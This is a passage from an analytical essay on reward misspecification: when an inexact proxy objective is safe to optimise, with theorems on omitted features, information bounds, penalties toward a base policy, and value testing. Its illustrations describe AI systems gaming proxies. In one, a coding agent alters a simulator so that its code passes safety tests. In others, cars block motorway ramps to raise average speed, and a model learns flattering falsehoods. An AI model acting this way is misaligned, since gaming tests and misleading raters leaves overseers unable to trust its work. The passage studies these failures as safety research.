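Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one kind of error, a proxy that omits some of what matters. They represent the state of the world as a list of $n$ features, such as each person's well-being or the amount of beauty. The true utility $u$ depends on all of these features, but the proxy $\hat u$ depends on only some. Resources are limited, so only states $s$ with $c(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $c$ is a cost function. Each feature also has a minimum value. Increasing any feature raises both the true utility and the cost, and it also raises the proxy score if the proxy includes that feature.

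Under these assumptions, an optimisation process that settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score drives every omitted feature to its floor. Neth reproduces the proof, which needs only one exchange. Suppose the process has settled on a state $s$ in which an omitted feature $k$ is still above its floor. Lower $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy score stays the same but the cost falls, which frees some resources. Spend them on a small increase $\delta$ in some feature $j$ that the proxy does include. The new state is affordable, and

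$$\hat u(s-\varepsilon e_k+\delta e_j)>\hat u(s),$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each feature. So $s$ did not have the highest proxy score after all. The proof doesn't require people to value the features in the proxy, so it also covers a proxy that merely correlates with the true value.

It does require every omitted feature to use resources that the agent could spend on something else. If rested workers produce more, cutting their rest frees nothing for production, so an agent that maximised output would leave them some rest even though its proxy omits rest. This protection would disappear if the agent found a way to produce without the workers.

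Neth works through an example with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, the feasible states satisfy $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the agent therefore maximises happiness alone, it ends near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

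The model doesn't specify the agent's route. Starting from (3, 3), the agent might use up the spare resources first and give up beauty only when it has to.

| Stage | Beauty | Happiness (the proxy score) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
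| All beauty given up | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy score rises at every stage. True utility rises at first and then falls faster and faster, because each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08. An agent that started at (2, 2) could likewise pass through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, and end with a true utility of 4.25. That is slightly higher than at the start, but much lower than if the agent had stopped at (4, 2).

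### When leaving things out does harm

The start at (2, 2) shows that driving beauty to zero can still be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which this kind of optimisation does harm, and proposed one that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every number $t$, the states with $u(s)\ge t$ and $c(s)\le 0$ form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. The condition does not include the floors. It implies that nobody could keep lowering one feature for ever and make up for it with another, because eventually the resources would run out or utility would fall below $t$.

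Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if omissions can reduce true utility without limit. That is, for any proxy that omits something and any level of utility, however low, lowering the floor of some omitted feature far enough makes optimisation end with true utility at or below that level. If the floor for beauty were −10 instead of 0, the agent in Neth's example would end with a true utility of about −5.7.

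Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem concerns what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the agent that starts at (2, 2) makes things better. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than a certain level, then every state is at least that good, and the set of affordable states at or above that level goes on without end. To show how odd this is, Neth replaces $x+y$ with a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1,

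$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}.$$

This function ranks all states in the same order as before, and the agent still ends up in the same corner, but Compactness now fails. The proxy failure in the example did not depend on whether things could get worse without limit, so Compactness can't be the right explanation of it.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so it can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance compares outcomes with the state $s_0$ in which the process starts. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor in $s_0$, and

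$$u(s_0)>u(s)$$

for every feasible state $s$ in which that feature is at its floor. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than the one it started from.

In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts, because the best state contains beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), since the best feasible state without beauty is worth 4.25. The two conditions separate a missed opportunity from a real loss, which Compactness does not. Neth also measures how large each is. Maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 units less than the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find out how to measure beauty and optimise for both.

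Minimal Balance and Actual Balance also assume less about value than Compactness does, which is another reason to prefer them. Compactness depends on the numbers a utility function assigns. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only an order of better and worse, which can be incomplete. Someone who believes a teacher's life and a musician's life are on a par can therefore accept Actual Balance, even though no single utility function represents that belief.

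Whether flourishing satisfies Actual Balance depends on how the parts of flourishing combine. If they multiply, as in the flourishing benchmark's geometric mean, the condition holds in any world that has some of everything. If they add up, a large enough gain in one part can make up for the complete loss of another. Neth finds the condition plausible and gives the example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps do better research overall even if each paper were slightly less significant, but publishing more papers wouldn't help if they had no significance at all.

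All these results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth emphasises that they don't establish how soon it gets there. An agent that stops early may do only good. The model also assumes that the agent causes every change and faces no uncertainty. Real agents don't control everything that matters to people, and they may be unable to reduce the things they don't control to their minimum.

### How much information a safe objective needs

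Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much work it would take to write a better proxy, which none of the results above do. They treat the true reward function $r^*$ as unknown, one of many the designer might have, and use the mutual information $\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)$, which is how much knowing the proxy $\hat r$ reduces uncertainty about $r^*$. Suppose the designer sends the agent a message about the designer's preferences, such as a set of rules or a record of people's choices between outcomes, and the agent builds its proxy from the message alone. A message of fixed length must then contain at least $\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)$ bits.

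They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent knows nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected true reward from a policy chosen in such ignorance is the contemporary value, $V_0$. In the second, an agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to anyone's preferences. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward from this approach is the primordial value, $\overline V$.

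Marklund and colleagues expect $\overline V$ to be close to zero, with a small standard deviation $\overline\sigma$, and $V_0$ to be much higher. They choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and call any value below it catastrophic. In one of their examples, an electricity company already runs its grid reasonably well, and would keep that value if it got a coding agent that did nothing. A very capable agent could instead maximise a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent would loosen the settings that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. The grid would have fewer outages but a higher risk of a disastrous blackout.

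To state the theorem they need one more quantity, attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, and two further conditions hold, then

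$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

The second factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$, it is

$$a\log_2\frac ab+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

It is large when acceptable performance is far better than what an arbitrary goal would produce.

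A small case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be attainable. In each group, one outcome in 1,024 is safe. Pointing to a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. But the designer must choose the proxy without knowing which group will be attainable, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top of every group, which takes about 10,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, in which each entry is a safe outcome to aim for if the earlier ones are out of reach.

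They argue that the plan would be impossibly long for a real system. Each outcome is a complete record of what the coding agent will observe, so specifying a single safe one might take terabytes. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so the plan might need millions or billions of them.

### How realistic the conditions are

One of the two further conditions is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about any other blackout. Human preferences plainly do not work this way, and if they did, learning a reward function from examples would be pointless. Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells, and rewards are identical within a cell and independent between cells. The bound keeps the same form, but $p$ is now the attainability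 of the most attainable cell.

They doubt that this makes the task manageable. They suggest that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and $1/p$ stays as large as before.

This suggestion is important but open to doubt. An exact record of the future is hard to bring about mainly because it includes details that no agent controls, such as the wording of every request. Those details rarely determine whether a power grid is safe, so outcomes that differ only in such details belong in the same cell. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the multiplier $1/p$ falls from a million to less than two.

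The other factor, the divergence, also has to be enormous before the bound reaches terabytes. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. Even if $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is much less than the amount of human writing in a large language model's training data. For the formula to give terabytes, an arbitrary goal would have to produce outcomes worth almost exactly zero almost every time. A standard deviation of 0.02 is enough by itself to give the 0.01 in this example. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a safe proxy might need far more information, but the formula doesn't show that the amount is prohibitive unless its inputs are extreme.

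The remaining condition is that the range of results an agent can bring about carries no information about what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* itself gives reasons to expect that the world does carry such information. People have long been improving the world and still are, and they evolved to suit it, which is why they need oxygen and live where there is oxygen. These reasons concern how the world would go without the agent, rather than the full range of results the agent could bring about. But an agent can usually leave things alone, so its options usually include a world that people have shaped to their liking.

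Finally, the theorem describes an agent that knows its environment, fully maximises its proxy and is not corrected after the designer fixes that proxy. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system does not explicitly maximise an objective once deployed, but leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also changes the two reference points. The upper one becomes the baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent at all. The lower one becomes the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events that has a very simple description and no connection to human preferences. Catastrophe is now a matter of degree. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

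$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city. If every block in the world were replaced at random, the city would be gone. The orthogonal value represents this loss. A malicious agent could do worse by building the city that this player dreads, in which every structure looks like a giant spider. In a simpler grid world, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. With $\eta$ at 0.5, performance would be catastrophic at 3.9 or below.

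The new definition is still an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose a method of building agents for the grid world gives a return of 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Its average return is 9, which is above the baseline, so the method isn't catastrophic to any degree under this definition, even though one agent in ten would undo everything people had achieved.

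### Holding the agent back

If a safe proxy needs more information than a designer can provide, another option is to optimise a poor proxy less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about this that they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then chooses the mixture $P$ that maximises

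$$\lambda\times(\text{expected proxy reward under }P)\;-\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the agent stays at $P_0$. As $\lambda$ grows, it behaves more like a full maximiser restricted to the policies in the starting mixture.

According to the theorem, for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues prove this by shrinking the true reward by a factor and adding random noise to make a proxy. A small enough factor hides almost all the information. But as $\lambda$ rises from zero, the agent's expected true value grows at a rate equal to that factor times the average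 variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small push toward the proxy helps on average.

The gain may be very small. Suppose two starting policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, so choosing between them at random gives 0.50 on average. Even with an exact copy of the true reward and $\lambda=1$, the agent picks the better one only about 55% of the time, which raises the average to 0.51.

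Marklund and colleagues prove only that some improvement, of unknown size, is possible with a proxy made from the true reward. This is weaker than their claim that limiting capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their proof does not show that any positive $\lambda$ would help a developer who already has a different proxy, and it gives no method for finding a value that would. "Limit on capability" is also a loose description of $\lambda$, because it restricts how far the agent's behaviour moves from its starting point while the agent still has complete knowledge of its environment.

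### What each sense of "perfect" requires

These theorems have different implications for the three senses in which a proxy can be perfect. A proxy that is perfect over policies is possible, since doubling every true reward would produce one. But Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent can adjust its behaviour in small steps, no useful proxy short of this standard is guaranteed to avoid reversals. The information bound applies to much less ambitious proxies, since a fixed proxy has to meet it just to keep a very capable agent above the safety threshold. If that much information is unobtainable, a fixed proxy can't keep such an agent safe, and so can't be perfect either.

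A proxy that is perfect at the optimum is easier to find in a known environment, because many reward functions share the same best policy. But where Minimal Balance holds, a proxy that omits features can't share the true objective's best policy. The best policy also changes with the environment. For example, persuading people to accept a vaccine is the best policy only in a town that has the vaccine. A proxy fixed in advance must have the right best policy in every environment the agent might encounter, and this requirement multiplies the number of bits in the bound.

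In Neth's model, true utility depends only on the state of the world, so the model gives no reason to want more than a proxy that is perfect over end states. If the true reward also counts what happens along the way, such a proxy can easily rank a worse option above a better one. For example, an agent might have two routes to an end state worth 10. The harmful route always succeeds but does harm worth −5 on the way, while the harmless route fails one time in a hundred and ends in a state worth 0. The expected true value is 5 for the harmful route and 9.9 for the harmless one, but their expected proxy values are 10 and 9.9. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore do the harm to gain one percentage point of reliability.

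## The case that an inexact objective can be good enough

Most theorems about inexact objectives describe an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. But those who think an inexact objective can be good enough start from the fact that people do each other a lot of good, even though their goals for one another are inexact too. They also ask for less than perfection. The future need only be much better than the present, or at least better than it would have been without the AI system.

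### A brother with too much power

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, uses his brother as an example. His brother cares about him in an ordinary human way, which presumably doesn't match Turner's values exactly. Yet Turner expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values (he grants that it could be bad for other reasons). So either his brother's concern is perfect, or his brother's rule would produce nothing of value, or powerful optimisation does not always turn an imperfect aim into a disaster. Turner favours the last option, though he has since called his presentation of the argument somewhat confused.

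Turner disputes the idea that hard optimisation magnifies small errors, which he illustrates with a raffle. The winner may choose between a book worth 10 and some widgets worth 1 each. Her errors in judging their value have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With ten widgets, the most attractive one will look worth about 7 on average, and she will usually take the book. With a thousand, it will look worth about 14, and she will almost certainly take a widget. Turner replies that he knows his own judgement can fail this way, so he would never decide how to treat his brother by rating a trillion plans and carrying out the one he rated highest.

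One objection is that natural selection built people's concern for their relatives over a very long time, and AI systems have no such history. Turner answers that this explains where the concern came from, not how it works. The concern also still works in a modern world very different from the one in which it evolved.

Turner's evidence is weak, because it consists of what he imagines he would do if he were far more intelligent. But his argument doesn't need much evidence, because a single imperfect agent that would leave much of value is enough to refute the claim that imperfection is always fatal. His example can't show how often an AI system's imperfections would be harmless.

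### Other people as a test case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the fragility argument, on which a near miss in values could lose almost everything, to human beings. Two sets of values may agree about familiar cases, but hard optimisation searches far beyond those cases, where the agreement may break down. This reasoning isn't specific to machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily repeat one perfect experience for ever, or live in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky used these preferences as examples of values that would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. On a strict enough version of the argument, even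 the change in your own values from reading a good book would count as a ruinous near miss.

A defender of strict fragility could say that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". The defender could also accept that other people would be as bad as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that. In his view, much of the problem lies in imagining anyone with total power. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one person from becoming a dictator.

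A commenter on his essay compares the arrival of powerful AI systems to population growth. Every new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people think this makes population growth bad for them. The comparison works only while the newcomers need the existing people or can't overpower them. As Carlsmith points out, a world of many competing AI systems would be little comfort if none of them cared about people and people had nothing to bargain with.

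### Are people just weak optimisers?

The usual reply to both arguments is that people are not extreme optimisers. They consider a few plans, get tired and stop when the result seems fine, so they never consider the strange options where their imperfect concern for others would fail. A superintelligent system might consider those options routinely.

This reply is plausible, but it implies that imperfection alone is not fatal. On this account, the danger comes from combining imperfection with extreme optimisation, so reducing either one would help. Turner also asks why a highly intelligent agent would search so hard when it could foresee that doing so would defeat its purpose. The answer depends on that purpose. Turner treats his ratings of plans as fallible guesses about what is good for his brother, so a suspiciously high rating gives him a reason to check. An agent whose final goal is the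 proxy has no reason to distrust a high score, because by its own standard the score is not a mistake.

Designers could try to build an agent that treats its proxy as an estimate of human values. The Arbital entry on Goodhart's curse warns that optimisation would also magnify any error in how they defined "an estimate of human values". Turner would say that people care about one another without a precise definition of this kind. Neither side can explain in detail how human concern stays directed at other people, so it is hard to know whether engineers could copy it.

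### Giving an AI system its own concept of flourishing

Steven Byrnes has proposed a method that doesn't depend on a precise definition. It is meant for AI systems that learn somewhat as the brain does, by building a world model and attaching a positive or negative value to each thought. As an illustration, he asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire says the moon is wonderful. Readers might then come to like anything that involves the moon, from posters to space travel, and hate the thought of someone blowing it up.

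Byrnes would produce the same effect on purpose. A system that has learned from enough human language will have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand what people mean. Developers would look for the internal activity that goes with the concept, for example by checking what is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They would give that activity a very high value and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. The system would then prefer plans that fit its concept of human flourishing. Byrnes doesn't expect it to convince itself that miserable people are flourishing, because it would judge any plan to deceive itself by the values it had beforehand.

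He does expect the concept to cause trouble. The developers might pick out the wrong activity inside the system, such as its concept of somebody saying "human flourishing", so they would have to study its internal workings carefully. Even the right concept is a loose set of associations. Health, friendship, freedom and pleasure often go together in ordinary life, but a system that learned more, or considered very unfamiliar plans, might find that they conflicted. The developers would have no control over what it then came to value. It might, for instance, stop people from changing their own bodies and minds, because the flourishing of altered people was a poor match for "human" flourishing. A commenter on the proposal adds that a system can't value a distinction it can't perceive, so one that couldn't tell a happy smile from a pained one would end up promoting both.

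Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. Whether it would be good enough depends on how much a concept learned from familiar cases can go wrong in unfamiliar ones before the future loses most of its value.

### Roughly right everywhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim that maximising human ratings would kill everyone, one participant argues that an objective can safely be slightly wrong as long as it is approximately correct everywhere. On this view, the danger comes from an objective that fits the cases people checked but is wildly wrong elsewhere.

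A short calculation supports this. Let $f$ be the true value and $g$ the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $x^*$ be the option that is truly best and $\hat x$ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

$$f(\hat x)\;\ge\;g(\hat x)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;g(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;f(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimises. For example, if values run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

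The calculation also shows that the proxy doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it doesn't badly overrate the option the agent chooses or badly underrate the best one. An objective can therefore underrate most options by any amount and still be good enough, provided it overrates none by much and rates at least one excellent available option highly.

The other participant in the dialogue objects that ordinary imprecision can do harm too. At the age of 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light, quick books. His page count was not roughly right everywhere, because it badly overrated light reading, and the example shows that a proxy can go badly wrong even in familiar situations. His partner in the dialogue thinks human ratings often go wrong in this way. Someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park standing in queues may find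 that the queues take up only 30% of the memory, and will rate the day from that memory.

The objector also argues that his own concept of happiness is fuzzy, so an AI system doesn't have to learn one exact version of it. With a trillion examples, it might learn limits on every dimension that matters. If it then decided that people were better off living as computer emulations, he wouldn't mind, but he would be horrified if it made unconscious copies that only acted happy. His partner concedes that a system with this concept as its goal might turn out all right, but doubts that training on ratings would produce that goal, because the system could score higher by pursuing the ratings themselves. Byrnes's plan would avoid this particular problem, since it sets the value of the concept directly.

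### What testing can establish

If an objective has to be roughly right everywhere, developers need some way of checking that it is. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study what such a check could achieve. In their model, researchers confirm that an agent's value function $g$ resembles the human one, $f$, and then let the agent optimise the world. One kind of optimiser gives each state $x$ a probability proportional to

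$$p(x)\,e^{k\,g(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the state's initial probability and $k$ is the agent's optimising power. They call $g$ catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as $k$ grows without limit, whatever the initial probabilities and whichever optimiser the agent uses.

In the simplest example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1, so it chooses the collision. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and one such mistake would still cause a crash.

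Cross and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose researchers sample states at random and confirm that the agent's values are almost always close to the human ones. However strict they make this test, some catastrophic value function will pass it. One example is the human value function with a very thin spike added at the worst possible state. The sample will probably miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

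The theorem shows that random testing can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how likely a catastrophe is. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked function is unnatural and that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. They considered assuming that training favours simple functions, but the probability of a catastrophe could then take almost any value, depending on how simplicity is defined.

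Cross and colleagues also have a result about a more natural mistake, the kind of proxy in Neth's list that includes every good but weights them wrongly. They imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that such an agent will at least end up where it can't improve one good without losing some of another. But each of these compromises is the favourite of some agent that values all the right goods. Getting the list of goods right is therefore good enough only if people would accept every efficient compromise between them. That seems unlikely for flourishing, since few people would accept perfect health with no freedom.

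### Staying where the proxy works

A proxy that is badly wrong in some situations may still be useful if the agent avoids them. *Correlated Proxies* turns this idea into a method. It starts with a base policy $\pi_0$, an ordinary, familiar way of behaving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters.

In one of its experiments, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people normally do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the ramps onto the motorway, so that traffic there flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait forever. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation under normal driving was no evidence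 about what would happen if cars did.

To state the method exactly, let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the visit counts from Skalse and colleagues' proof, scaled to add up to 1 so that they give the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on each action in each state. Let $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average true and proxy rewards of the policy, weighted by these shares. Let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and let $r$ be their correlation, which must be positive. The distance between the new policy and the base policy is

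$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

which is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The central theorem is then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy. The right side contains the improvement in the proxy, minus a penalty for moving away from that policy.

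The penalty comes from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. After rescaling, the proxy is the sum of a part that follows the true reward, with weight $r$, and an unrelated part, with weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The unrelated part averages zero under the base policy. A new policy can raise its proxy score by more often reaching situations where the unrelated part is high, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that part's average to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem subtracts this worst case from the gain in proxy score, and the rest must come from the true reward.

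Suppose $r$ is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations at a distance of $\chi^2=1$ is sure to raise the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. Another policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations, but at a distance of $\chi^2=9$. The lower bound on its true reward gain is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, or about −0.38, so it may be worse than the base policy despite its higher proxy score.

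The theorem suggests that developers should maximise

$$\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A stronger correlation makes the penalty smaller. This objective never favours a policy whose guarantee is worse than zero, because the agent could always do better by keeping to the base policy. But it doesn't ensure an improvement, and a weak correlation makes one hard to guarantee. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r$ at 0.8, a policy must achieve more than 60% of that maximum for the bound to be positive, and with $r$ at 0.3 it must achieve more than 95%.

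Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. This penalty compares the two policies' actions rather than the situations they lead to. In a task with many steps, it can be small even when those situations differ greatly. For example, an agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

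*Correlated Proxies* compares the methods on five tasks. The table gives the true reward achieved, so higher is better. Both penalties use the $\chi^2$ distance.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
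| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

On every task, the agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better when penalized for departing from the base policy's situations and actions. For traffic and blood sugar, the penalized agent closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. For pandemic control, it closed only 11%. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdown decisions, and staying close to the base policy avoided a disaster but did not correct for that omission.

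These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and a developer with only a proxy couldn't choose it that way. But the penalty on situations worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

### The price of a weaker penalty

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly how much a language model loses by training on a proxy when a penalty keeps it near its starting point. They use the standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with strength $\lambda$. The best model under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where $\hat r$ is the response's proxy score. This is the optimiser in Cross and colleagues' model, with a finite power,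 $1/\lambda$.

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $N=\hat r-r^*$ the proxy's error on a response. Compared with an ideal model trained on $r^*$ under the same penalty, the loss of true reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(r^*,\;w\left(1-\frac{e^{N/\lambda}}{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[e^{N/\lambda}]}\right)\right).$$

Here $w$ is how much more likely the ideal model $\pi^*$ is to give a response than the original model was, and the covariance is over the original model's responses. An error that is the same for every response cancels out. Any other error enters through an exponential, so its effect can grow very fast as the penalty weakens.

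For example, suppose a model gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a flattering falsehood 1% of the time. The true value of the honest answer is 1 and that of the falsehood is 0, but the proxy scores them 1 and 2. With $\lambda$ at 1, training raises the share of falsehoods to about 3%. At 0.2 the share is 60%, and at 0.1 it is over 99%. The proxy's score was wrong for only 1% of the model's original responses, and this error made little difference until the penalty became weak.

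Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that averaging several reward models helps. If the models' errors average out to zero, the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models, so using a hundred models instead of one would cut the bound on the loss to about a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share, and the participants in the dialogue are worried about systematic errors of this kind. If every rater forgets the queues, every reward model trained on their ratings will leave them out too. Another problem is that models trained on comparisons learn which of two responses people prefer but not by how much, so their errors can be very large even when they predict every preference correctly.

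### When good enough holds

An inexact objective is good enough for an agent that optimises without limit if, among the outcomes the agent can bring about, the objective seriously overrates none and gives a high score to at least one that is very good. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, so neither a good track record nor a large random sample of cases can guarantee that the objective will still meet this condition.

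When a penalty keeps an agent near a base policy, the proxy only has to correlate well with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. The penalty has to stay in force, and the base policy has to be acceptable already, since the guarantee is only that the agent will do no worse than that policy. The guarantee covers harm done while the agent pursues its goal if the true reward counts that harm.

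The second set of conditions is easier to meet, but it restricts what the agent can achieve. If the agent does anything that the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody has cured Alzheimer's disease, so a base policy copied from today's doctors would almost never lead to a cure. A strong penalty would keep the agent from finding one. Weakening the penalty would let it search, but with methods on which nobody had checked the proxy.

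## The case that a goal about the end state leaves the route open

An agent free to invent its own methods may find that the quickest route to a good future involves treating the people who live through the change terribly. If its objective depends only on the end state, it has no reason to choose another route.

### Two routes to the same future

In an invented example, a society's flourishing is 50 a year, and an AI system can raise it to 100 by either of two routes. The slow route gives 60 a year for ten years and 100 a year after that. The fast route closes the farms, hospitals and schools and rebuilds them all at once, so flourishing is 0 for three years and 100 a year after that.

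A proxy that is perfect over end states gives both routes the same score, because both lead to a permanent level of 100. It gives the agent no reason to favour or avoid the fast route. If the fast route led to 100.1 instead of 100, the agent would take it.

Counting every year seems to be the natural correction, but the result depends on how one counts.

| Way of judging | Slow route | Fast route | Better route |
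|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Total over ten years | 600 | 700 | Fast |
| Shortfall from a constant 100, discounted at 10% a year | 260 | 271 | Slow |
| Sum of the square roots of the first ten years | 77.5 | 70 | Slow |
| No year may fall below 50 | Passes | Fails | Slow |

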